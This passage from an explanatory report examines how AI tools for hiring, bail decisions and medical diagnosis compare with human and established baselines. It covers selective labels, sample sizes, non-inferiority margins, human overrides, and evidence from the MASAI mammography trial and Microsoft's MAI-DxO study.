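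Many highly experienced applicants left, so an employer might not welcome the loss. Among applicants in the top tenth for experience, 89% of the control group continued, compared with 36% of those invited to record an interview. Women were also about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, although men and women in the control group were equally likely to continue.

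The next table applies these losses to the invented employer with 500 applicants and 100 jobs. It assumes that the people who drop out are as good on average as those who stay, and that nobody drops out when the employer uses only résumés.

| Method | Validity | Applicants left | Gain over random hiring, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured live interview | .19 | 400 | .24 |
| Recorded interview scored by AI | .30 | 235 | .28 |
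| AI résumé screener | .30 | 500 | .42 |
| Structured live interview | .42 | 400 | .53 |

A tool with a validity of .30 loses a third of its gain if it depends on recorded interviews, which leaves it barely ahead of the managers. Even a recorded interview with a validity of .42 would produce a gain of only .39, less than the résumé screener's. Comparing validities alone would miss this loss, because researchers calculate them only from the people who took part.

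The loss can be larger. On micro1, about 75% of the people invited to the 30-to-40-minute AI interview never completed it. That would leave the invented employer with 125 applicants for 100 jobs, and a tool with a validity of .30 would raise performance by only about .11. The same dropout rate would matter much less to an employer with 5,000 applicants for 100 jobs, reducing its gain by about a quarter. Only 16% of those who did not complete the interview reported a new job five months later, which Aka and colleagues take as a sign that they were searching less actively.

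### Who gets through

Avery and colleagues found that the AI rated women and applicants from under-represented minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic people, higher than the recruiters did. Men made up 59% of those interviewed, 42% of the AI's top tenth and 63% of the recruiters' top tenth. Minority applicants made up 42% of the AI's top tenth and 30% of the recruiters'. A comparison with the incumbent process therefore also favours the tool for these groups, although the recorded format had already discouraged some women.

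A much larger study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The employers used pymetrics, whose software recommends applicants based on how they play online games. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of .90, which is above the usual benchmark of .80. But US guidelines consider each job separately. Among the positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% had a ratio below .80 and a statistically significant gap, even after correcting for the hundreds of positions tested. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to these positions.

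The pymetrics games had an average ratio of .84 across positions. A structured interview, the best validated alternative, would also give a ratio of about .84, and a cognitive test about .48, assuming the average score gaps that Sackett and colleagues report and a cut-off that passes 58.3% of White applicants. This comparison is rough because only 40% of the applicants stated their race and the score gaps come from other jobs. Campion concludes from his review that machine learning does not increase group differences and may slightly reduce them, but the pymetrics data cannot be used to test this because they do not include the employers' earlier methods.

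Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether the games predict performance, and pymetrics' training method gives some reason to doubt that they do. For each client, pymetrics uses at least 50 current employees in the role as examples of suitable people and random profiles from its database as examples of unsuitable ones. The model learns to recognise people who resemble the existing staff, so it reproduces much of the employer's earlier selection, including its mistakes.

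A shared vendor can also reject the same applicants at many employers, a problem no single employer can see. Of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were not recommended for any of them, more than independent decisions would produce. To bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, an applicant would have to submit about 25 applications through pymetrics, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The human process did better on this measure. When Bommasani and colleagues examined an earlier study that had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, the rate of rejection by every employer was close to what independent decisions would produce.

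### Established tests and structured interviews

Campion claims that machine learning predicts job performance at least as well as existing hiring procedures. Some of the studies he cites use good measures of job performance. Liff and colleagues predicted supervisors' ratings of call centre and maintenance workers from video interviews, and Koenig and colleagues predicted the ratings of managers and technical professionals from assessment exercises. Campion describes these predictions as comparable in size to those of mental ability tests, which he puts at .20 before correction and .40 after.

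The .40 includes the kind of range correction that researchers have disputed since 2022. To make the figures comparable, the table uses the observed .20 for machine learning, corrected only for unreliable ratings using a reliability of .60. The last column assumes that the employer hires the top 20%.

| Method | Validity | Gain over random hiring, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured interview | .19 | .27 |
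| Cognitive test, studies since 2000 | .22 | .31 |
| Machine learning, from Campion's .20 | .26 | .36 |
| Cognitive test, 2022 estimate | .31 | .43 |
| Structured interview | .42 | .59 |

Campion's claim holds against unstructured interviews and roughly holds against cognitive tests, depending on the estimate used. It fails by a wide margin against structured interviews. The .26 figure is rough because it comes from a general description of a few studies in different jobs. Campion calls for more research on whether machine learning can be more valid than human raters.

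Few studies test an AI tool and an established method on the same applicants. Avery and colleagues' study comes close, because its recruiters scored answers to fixed questions on a fixed scale, which amounts to a structured interview. The AI did better than the recruiters, but the outcome being predicted was whether applicants would find work. Jabarian and Henkel compared two ways of conducting a guided interview, and people made the judgement in both. In Aka and colleagues' experiments, the recruiters without the AI report had only résumés and keyword scores, a much weaker baseline than a structured interview. None of the three studies tested whether an AI score or a cognitive test better predicts supervisors' ratings.

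A recent study tested a simple formula in a way that would also suit an AI tool. According to *Опыт уступил алгоритму* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, researchers asked 261 students and 269 hiring professionals to assess 30 real candidates for a job selling airline tickets. The participants saw each candidate's cognitive test result, conscientiousness questionnaire result, and interview rating. Some participants divided 100 points among the three measures, and a formula then used these weights to suggest a score for each candidate. The researchers compared all the predictions with the ratings that supervisors gave three months after hiring.

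Of the students who received the suggestions, 71% predicted more accurately than the average professional working without them. Participants often replaced the formula's score with their own, and they would have done better if they had always accepted the formula's. The study included only 30 candidates, so the results could differ for another group of applicants.

### Newer models and newer applicants

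Most of the evidence on outcomes concerns older technology. The scorer that Avery and colleagues tested uses RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and the pymetrics records end in 2022. Ul Haq and colleagues tested much newer models, including GPT-6 Luna, but only on judging whether CVs matched job descriptions. Avery and colleagues expect their results to be a lower bound, because AI will keep improving.

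Applicants have access to better AI too. Campion warns that they can use language models to cheat on unsupervised remote tests and to write whatever text an employer asks for. Aka and colleagues think résumés have already become less informative for this reason. A tool trained on answers people wrote themselves may therefore predict less accurately now than when researchers tested it. Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, reports research finding that AI interviews change how candidates behave and that the AI can't detect when they exaggerate their qualifications. The micro1 interviews did expose some unsupported claims, perhaps because they included follow-up questions on specific skills and a short coding task for technical jobs.

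## How should the comparison be run?

A perfectly fair comparison would apply both methods to the same people and then record everyone's outcome. An employer cannot do that, because it sees only the work of the people it hires. Similarly, a court cannot know whether a defendant it jailed would have come back for trial, and a bank cannot know whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determined who has a recorded outcome, or "label".

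### Outcomes that nobody sees

Medical statisticians encountered this problem long before computer scientists did. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work from 1983 on "verification bias", which arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they choose to examine further. Hiring researchers know the same problem as range restriction. The correction formulas fill in the missing ratings by assuming that the linear relationship between scores and performance also holds for the applicants an employer rejected.

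That is reasonable if managers hired using only information the assessor also has, but it can fail badly if they used something nobody wrote down, such as an impression from an interview. Suppose an employer has 200 applicants, half with strong CVs and half with weak ones.

| | Strong CV | Weak CV |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Hired | 60 | 10 |
| Hired and performed well | 48 | 8 |
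| Would have performed well if everyone had been hired | 65 | 30 |

The last row shows that the CV predicts a lot, but the employer never sees that row. Among the people hired, 80% of each group performed well, so the CV seems to predict nothing. This is because the managers hired only the ten weak-CV applicants who did very well in the interview, and those ten were much better than the other 90.

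Without making assumptions, an assessor can conclude only that between 8 and 98 of the weak-CV applicants would have performed well, and between 48 and 88 of the strong ones. The ranges overlap, so the records alone don't show which group is better. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) accepts ranges of this kind where the decision maker sees information the algorithm lacks. To get a single answer, it has to assume that, among people with the same recorded facts, selection was unrelated to how they would have turned out. It also has to assume that people of every kind had some chance of selection, which is false if an employer never hires anyone without a degree.

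Missing outcomes also distort how people judge their own decisions. *Who decides*, a Minneapolis Fed article, uses economist Alex Albright's work on bail to explain why. A judge's mistaken release or a bank's mistaken loan approval comes to light, but a mistaken refusal never does, and this may push decision makers to be too harsh. Similarly, an assessor who counts only bad hires would favour a manager who hires almost nobody.

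### Strict and lenient decision makers

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method called "contraction", which works around the problem by using the fact that some decision makers select more people than others. It suits settings where cases reach decision makers more or less at random.

Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 defendants in this way. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 170 miss their court date or commit a crime. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 105 do. The assessor starts with the lenient judge's 900 and removes the 200 whom the algorithm rates riskiest, leaving 700, the same number the strict judge released. If 85 of those 700 missed their court date or committed a crime, the algorithm has done better than the strict judge by 20 cases. The assessor has not had to guess any outcomes, because those of all 900 are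 on record.

The algorithm chooses only among people the lenient judge had already approved, so part of its performance is due to that judge. The algorithm also can't be tested at a release rate above the lenient judge's. In hiring, the samples are usually too small for this method. If one manager hires 30 of 100 applicants and another hires 10, the assessor compares two groups of ten.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied these ideas to bail decisions in New York City, where cases were assigned to judges almost at random. It counted mostly failures to appear in court as crime. In one simulation, an algorithm that decided who went to jail could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime.

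The simulation behind these figures assumes that jailed defendants would have had the same failure rates as released defendants with similar records. If judges had noticed something worrying that the records left out, the real rates would be higher and the gains smaller, so the researchers used the differences between lenient and strict judges as a check. Judges may also care about things the algorithm was not predicting, such as violent crime or racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, and narrow racial disparities at the same time. The simulation also assumes that no one overrules the algorithm, but real judges can.

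Comparisons between judges can mislead if the judges differ in skill as well as strictness. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an invented example in which three judges each hear 1,000 cases. The person was negligent in 600 of each judge's cases and careful in the other 400.

| Judge | Found liable | Negligent people found liable | Careful people found liable |
|---|---|---|---|
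| 1 | 590 | 570 | 20 |
| 2 | 540 | 420 | 120 |
| 3 | 510 | 330 | 180 |

Judge 1 found 240 more negligent people liable than judge 3 did, and 160 fewer careful ones. A researcher who looked only at the first column might think that judge 1 was like judge 3 but caught 80 more borderline cases. Any method that assumes judges differ only in how strict they are would get this comparison wrong.

### Random assignment

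An employer that can run an experiment doesn't need to know how the rejected applicants would have performed. It can split its 500 applicants at random, put 250 through each process and hire the best 50 from each. Random assignment makes the two pools similar on average, so a difference between the two groups of hires comes from the process or from luck. Jabarian and Henkel's trial of AI interviews in the Philippines worked this way.

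Comparing results before and after a launch is much weaker because, as Liu and colleagues point out, new prediction tools often arrive alongside other changes. Pretrial detention in New Jersey fell sharply after the state introduced a risk assessment in 2017, but a wider reform movement was under way, so it is hard to say how much the tool contributed.

When the law requires a person to make the decision, researchers can randomise whether that person sees the system's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is enough to measure the change in errors, even though nobody can count all the errors. The table gives an invented example for a judge who either releases defendants or requires them to pay cash bail to get out.

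| Per 1,000 defendants | Judge alone | Judge with a risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and behaved | 600 | 605 |
| Released and misbehaved | 150 | 135 |
| Given cash bail | 250 | 260 |

Nobody knows how many of the people given cash bail would have behaved if released. But because cases were randomly chosen to come with a score, the total number of people who would have behaved should be about the same in both columns. With the score, the judge released five more people who behaved, and so must have set unnecessary bail for five fewer. The judge also released 15 fewer people who misbehaved, which makes 20 fewer errors in all. The defendants must not know whether the judge saw a score, since that might change how they behave.

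The same data give upper and lower bounds on how well the score would do by itself, even though no case in the experiment was decided by the score alone. The bounds are close together if the judge and the score mostly agreed, because the judge then released most of the people the score would have released.

### How many people does a test need?

The sample has to be large enough to detect a difference that matters. Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting it, which they call 80% power, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. For correlations, the usual method converts each r to a new scale:

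z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

The advantage of this scale is that chance error is about the same size at every value of r. The number of people needed is then:

number needed = (2.80 ÷ difference in z)² + 3

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% test, and 0.84, for 80% power. A validity of .30 has a z of .310 and chance has a z of 0, so about 85 people are enough to tell the invented screener from chance. A structured interview's validity of .42 has a z of .448, only .138 higher. With two separate groups, sampling error affects both correlations, so the squared term doubles and the assessor needs about 825 people in each group. Showing that the screener is worse than a structured interview therefore takes almost 20 times as many people in total as showing that it is better than a lottery.

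Testing both methods on the same people considerably reduces the number of people needed, because each person counts towards both correlations. The two correlations also share much of their chance error. An unusual group of employees or an odd set of ratings tends to push both in the same direction, and this shared error cancels out in the difference between them. The reduction is larger when the two sets of scores are more alike.

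| Design, for telling .30 from .42 | Total people needed |
|---|---|
| Separate groups | 1,650 |
| Same people, scores unrelated | 880 |
| Same people, scores correlate at .30 | 630 |
| Same people, scores correlate at .50 | 460 |
| Same people, scores correlate at .70 | 280 |

These numbers assume that performance is measured perfectly, in people neither method has selected. Supervisors' ratings with a reliability of .60 would lower the screener's correlation from .30 to .23 and raise the number of people needed from 85 to about 143. Averaging two supervisors' ratings would reduce that to about 114. If the employer had hired strictly by screener score, the correlation among its hires would be only about .11, and the assessor would need about 650 of them.

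A randomised trial of whole hiring processes is just as demanding. The screener should raise average performance by .15 of a standard deviation over the managers' unstructured interviews, or about .12 when measured by imperfect ratings. Detecting a gap of .12 takes 2 × (2.80 ÷ .12)², or about 1,100 hires from each process. At 100 hires a year, the invented employer would need 22 years to make all 2,200 hires.

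The employer could shorten the trial a little by running both methods on every applicant. If the two methods' scores are unrelated, about 20 of the 100 people each method chooses would be the same. The employer could hire those 20 and fill the other 80 places by lot from the 160 people whom only one method chose. Only those 80 hires would help show which method is better, because both methods chose the other 20. The trial would still take about 18 years. A vendor with many clients, or a group of employers filling the same kind of job, could finish one much sooner.

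### Better than the baseline, or not much worse?

A superiority test checks whether the system is better than the baseline. The system passes if the whole 95% range for the difference lies above zero. A non-inferiority test checks whether the system is no worse than the baseline by more than a small margin, which the assessor fixes beforehand. The system passes if the whole range lies above minus that margin. This test makes sense when the system has some other advantage, such as lower cost or faster answers.

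Finding no significant difference is not enough to pass either test. If an assessor compared the screener with structured interviews using 100 hires for each, the difference would be statistically significant only about 16% of the time. The other 84% of the time, a vendor could report "no significant difference" even though the screener is clearly worse. A non-inferiority test protects the employer because small samples produce wide confidence intervals, which tend to fail the test.

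The margin should reflect how much performance the employer is willing to give up. For an employer hiring the top 20% of applicants, a loss of .05 in validity lowers the average performance of hires by .07 of a standard deviation, or roughly 2% of output per person in skilled work. If the system saves more than that, accepting the loss is sensible. A smaller margin requires a larger study. If the system were exactly as valid as a structured interview, an assessor would need about 4,500 people in each group to show that its validity is less than .05 below the interview's, and about 1,170 for a margin of .10.

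A margin is too large if it exceeds the baseline's own advantage over chance. The managers' interviews have a validity of .19, so a margin of .20 would allow a lottery to pass. Losses can also add up if each newly approved system becomes the next baseline. Four replacements, each .05 worse than the last, would lower validity from .42 to .22 without any system failing its gate. An employer can avoid this by always comparing each new system with the original method.

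### Managers who overrule a test

This report has so far treated the system as if it decided alone, but in most organisations a person sees its output and can overrule it. In principle, that person's judgement should help. If the screener's scores and the managers' judgements were unrelated, a simple average of the two would have a validity of about .35, higher than either alone. In practice, people may not get this benefit.

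Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The main measure of quality was how long people stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training. Firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, so the researchers could compare sites with and without it. People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

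The researchers looked at 445 managers who had the test scores, and counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better colour rating. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people. At sites with exception rates that far above average, more than half of the test's benefit disappeared.

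Selective labels affect this study too, since nobody knows how long the passed-over applicants would have stayed. But some of them were hired at the same site in a later month. The greens among them stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though that estimate is imprecise. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than reds hired as exceptions, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than those reds.

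The managers might have accepted shorter stays in return for better work, but there was no sign of this at the firms with data on output per hour. A more serious weakness is that the data don't include job offers, so if a green turned down an offer and a yellow took the job, it looks like an exception. Restricting the analysis to sites and months with plenty of greens gave similar results. No firm hired strictly by the test, so the study doesn't show what would have happened without any managers. In *The Hiring Revolution*, an interview published by the economics consultancy Analysis Group, Hoffman says that the pattern varied across managers and that firms should guide human judgement, not remove it entirely.

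### Judges and risk scores

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, distinguished bail judges who overruled an algorithm well from those who did so badly. They studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where the algorithm recommends whether to release each defendant. They compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look less accurate just for being more lenient than the algorithm.

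That comparison needs the misconduct rate among everyone the algorithm would have released, including people the judges jailed. To estimate it, the researchers tracked how misconduct among defendants below a given risk score changed from judges who released few of them to judges who released nearly all. They then extended the trend to an imaginary judge who released every one. The result depends on extending the trend correctly, but other ways of extending it gave similar answers.

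On average, the judges' decisions to overrule the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to release against its advice. The other 10%, who did better than the algorithm, had similar politics and experience to the rest but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

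An average can therefore hide a few judges who add value. A court could let only those judges overrule the algorithm, provided it checked their performance on new cases.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found a less favourable result for the algorithm in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of cases, a judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a points system based on age and nine facts about criminal history. The interim data cover 1,891 cases.

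| Share of cases | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Score recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge went against the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Seeing the score made the judge agree with it slightly more often but did not significantly change the judge's errors. The score alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have set unnecessary bail for more people. Llama 3, a 2024 language model given the same facts, was also too harsh. The researchers varied the weight of an unnecessary bail decision from a hundredth to a hundred times that of a wrong release, and the evidence never favoured using the score alone. Even a carefully fitted rule for when to show the judge the score cut the error rate by only about one percentage point.

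The two studies' results differ partly because they made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and tested who was better at identifying risky defendants. The Wisconsin study used the recommendations unadjusted, with a cut-off much harsher than the judge's. Most defendants do not commit a new crime on release, so a harsher cut-off produces many unnecessary bail decisions even if the score ranks people well. A gate for a hiring tool should have each method select the same number of people, or a badly placed cut-off could be mistaken for a bad predictor. The Wisconsin results are also interim and come from one county.

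### Scores and recommendations

People may react to the form of the advice as well as its content. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks judges felt safer being lenient because they would take less blame for a mistake.

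*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, found much less influence. Reviewers at a selective college saw an applicant's score from one of two models, and which score they saw did not systematically change their decisions. This is good for applicants whose scores depend on an arbitrary choice of model. But it doesn't show that the reviewers were checking the scores, and reviewers who mostly ignore a score can't gain much from it.

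Liu and colleagues cite an earlier pilot in which researchers randomly gave some caseworkers a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. A gate that tested only the tool's predictions would not have detected this problem. Tests should therefore use the same screens, wording and instructions that people will have after launch.

### Are people and AI better together?

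*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 (Hedges' g, roughly the gap in standard deviations), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. Adding AI was therefore a clear success compared with people alone, but using only the AI or only the people, whichever was better, would have worked better on average.

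Picking the better of two results after seeing them makes the second baseline slightly too high, because the better result is often partly due to luck. If people and AI were equally good and each average came from 50 people or runs, the baseline would be about 0.08 too high, which is not enough to explain the gap of 0.23.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. One group of experiments used AI with 73% accuracy on two different tasks.

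| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Combinations did worst on decision tasks, where people choose between fixed options, as they do with a hiring or bail tool. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

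Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to do nearly all the work of finding papers and extracting their results. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, but again fell short of the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The studies vary a great deal, so neither average is a good forecast for a particular tool.

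Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update include the AI working alone. In the other 91%, the researchers compared people with AI against people without it, which can show that a tool helps but not whether it would do better without its users. An employer that wants to find out should test the person alone, the tool alone, and the person with the tool on the same applicants. If the law or its own policy requires a person to decide, the employer should base its deployment decision on the result for the person with the tool. Comparing that with the result for the tool alone then shows how much better or worse the requirement makes the decisions.

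In the 2026 data, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The finding is exploratory, but it fits the older research, in which people were useful for collecting information and a formula was better at combining it.

People also change how they work as a tool improves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters given a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. An employer that upgrades its screening software should therefore retest its recruiters with the new version, even if the software has already passed on its own.

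## What must AI beat in medicine and on the road?

Regulators of drugs, medical devices and driverless cars have chosen different baselines. A new drug may only have to beat a placebo, a new device may only have to match an older one, and under British law a driverless car should be at least as safe as a careful driver.

### Placebo or an existing treatment

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, made to look like the real one. Many patients recover anyway, so the placebo group shows how many would have recovered without the drug. An active comparator is a treatment already known to work.

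Suppose 60% of patients with an infection recover on a placebo, 80% on the standard drug, and 70% on a new drug. The new drug beats the placebo by 10 points, but if doctors switched to it from the standard drug, 10 more patients in every 100 would stay ill. The placebo corresponds to the lottery in hiring, and the standard drug to the best validated alternative.

In the United States, a company generally has to show that its drug works, but not that it works better than the drugs already on sale. Bodies that decide what to pay for tend to set a higher bar. NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England, compares a new drug with the treatments the service already uses. A drug can therefore be approved for sale but rejected for funding.

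The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for medical research, says that researchers should test a new treatment against the best proven one. It allows a placebo where no proven treatment exists, or where there are compelling scientific reasons to use one and patients who go without the proven treatment face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm.

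The main scientific reason to include a placebo is that a tie with an active comparator is hard to interpret. If two antidepressants do equally well, either both worked or neither did, and approved antidepressants often fail to beat a placebo in trials. A third group on placebo shows which happened. An employer comparing a screener with interviews can have the same problem. If its supervisors rate employees carelessly, even a good screener may correlate with the ratings no better than a useless one, at close to zero, so a tie between the screener and the interviews means little unless both clearly beat chance.

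### How standards can drift down

Drug researchers often run non-inferiority trials. A common rule lets the new drug fall short of the old one by up to half of the old drug's advantage over placebo. In the invented example, that advantage is 20 points, so the margin is 10 points. The table shows how often a new drug would pass in a trial with about 340 patients in each group.

| True cure rate of the new drug | Chance of passing |
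|---|---|
| 80%, the same as the old drug | 90% |
| 75% | 34% |
| 70% | 2.5% |

The trial nearly always stops a drug that is 10 points worse, but a drug that is 5 points worse gets through about a third of the time. If that drug becomes the comparator for the next trial, another drug 5 points worse could follow it. After four such steps, the cure rate would be 60%, the same as the placebo's. Any particular chain of four has a less than 1% chance of happening, but the risk grows when many companies run trials and each can choose the weakest approved drug as its comparator.

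Drift can also happen without a chain. If bacteria become resistant to the old drug and its advantage shrinks from 20 points to 5, a 10-point margin would let through a drug worse than a placebo. Testing against the best proven treatment prevents drift through a chain, but preventing this second kind requires fresh evidence that the old treatment still works.

### Devices that resemble earlier devices

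The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most moderate-risk devices through a route called 510(k). The maker names an earlier device, known as the predicate, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the maker must supply evidence that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

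The predicate, the older device a new one is compared with, may itself have reached the market by resembling an earlier device, and so on. The rule does not require the predicate to be the best device available. If one product finds 95% of cases of a disease and an older one finds 85%, a new product that finds 85% can name the older one as its predicate. In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine advised the FDA to replace this route, known as 510(k), partly because resembling an earlier device does not show that a device is safe or effective. Defenders reply that it lets in cheaper competitors and small improvements. A rule that always demanded superiority could give the first good product a monopoly.

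The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025, and well over 90% of them had come through 510(k). In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading them. It was a new kind of device with no predicate, so it had to meet absolute pass marks in a trial, finding more than 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clearing more than 82.5% of those without it. IDx-DR could then serve as a predicate for later eye-screening software.

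Studies that test hiring software by its agreement with human raters use the raters as the predicate, the existing standard that a new product is compared with. If a second vendor then trained its software to match the first vendor's scores, that software would repeat the raters' shared mistakes and add some of its own.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial compared AI with a strong existing process, the usual Swedish practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

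*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned between April 2021 and December 2022. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors found before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The figures for cancers found at screening come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also reports a 44.2% cut in reading work.

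| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set the margin at 20% more, so the AI passed, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%. The 20% margin would have allowed about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women, which some health services might not accept in return for less reading work. The trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes no difference.

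The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) for the AI group. Finding more cancers raises it even if some of them would never have caused harm. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the remaining 1.2 would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them sooner might still help. Interval cancers are a better test because they are the cancers that screening missed.

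The researchers also ran an interim analysis to check for harm. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, it covered 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so it was evidence only that detection had not got worse.

The result applies to places where two radiologists read each scan. Many American clinics use one, so their existing process is different. A Korean study in a single-reader programme found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without. Another trial replaced one of two radiologists with AI, found slightly more cancers, and met its non-inferiority test. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average across the three studies but advises against using that average because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

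### Were the doctors the right comparison?

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a patient's case by asking questions and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

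The AI looks 3.8, 2.3 or 1.7 times as accurate as the doctors, depending on whether the doctors could look things up and how unusual the cases were. The 3.8 ratio is a poor guide to practice because doctors can consult references at work.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or the AI then questioned a separate AI model that had the full case file and released only what was asked for. If someone ordered a test that the original case did not include, the model made up a plausible result, because "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant.

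In that version, 21 doctors averaged 20%, and the best of them scored 41%. All were generalists, 17 of them in primary care. They averaged 11.8 minutes per case and could not consult references, partly because the published answers were online. Each worked alone, whereas MAI-DxO imitates a panel of five doctors with different roles, and its most accurate version combined several panels.

*의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that patients with such unusual illnesses would normally see specialists. Nori and colleagues raise it themselves, asking whether the right comparison is one physician or a whole hospital team. They consider it unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of cases.

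The right baseline depends on the setting. In a remote clinic with no specialists nearby, a generalist with references currently makes the diagnosis, so 83% against 36% is a reasonable first comparison. In a large teaching hospital, a team makes it, and the study did not test teams. In primary care, the important decision may be whether to refer a patient and to which specialist, which a doctor can get right without naming the disease.

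Every journal case involved a serious illness, so the test also could not show how often the system would wrongly diagnose disease in healthy people. A system that tends to suspect rare conditions does well on cases chosen for being rare, but in general practice it could send many healthy patients for tests.

A hospital choosing software also has to consider how MAI-DxO compares with the model inside it. In the 2025 version, that model, OpenAI's o3, scored 78.6% with a simple prompt and none of Microsoft's additions. Adding the panel raised accuracy to 81.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and cut the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. MAI-DxO looked four times as accurate as generalists, but its main advantage over o3 alone was cheaper testing. Microsoft now plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact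 with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

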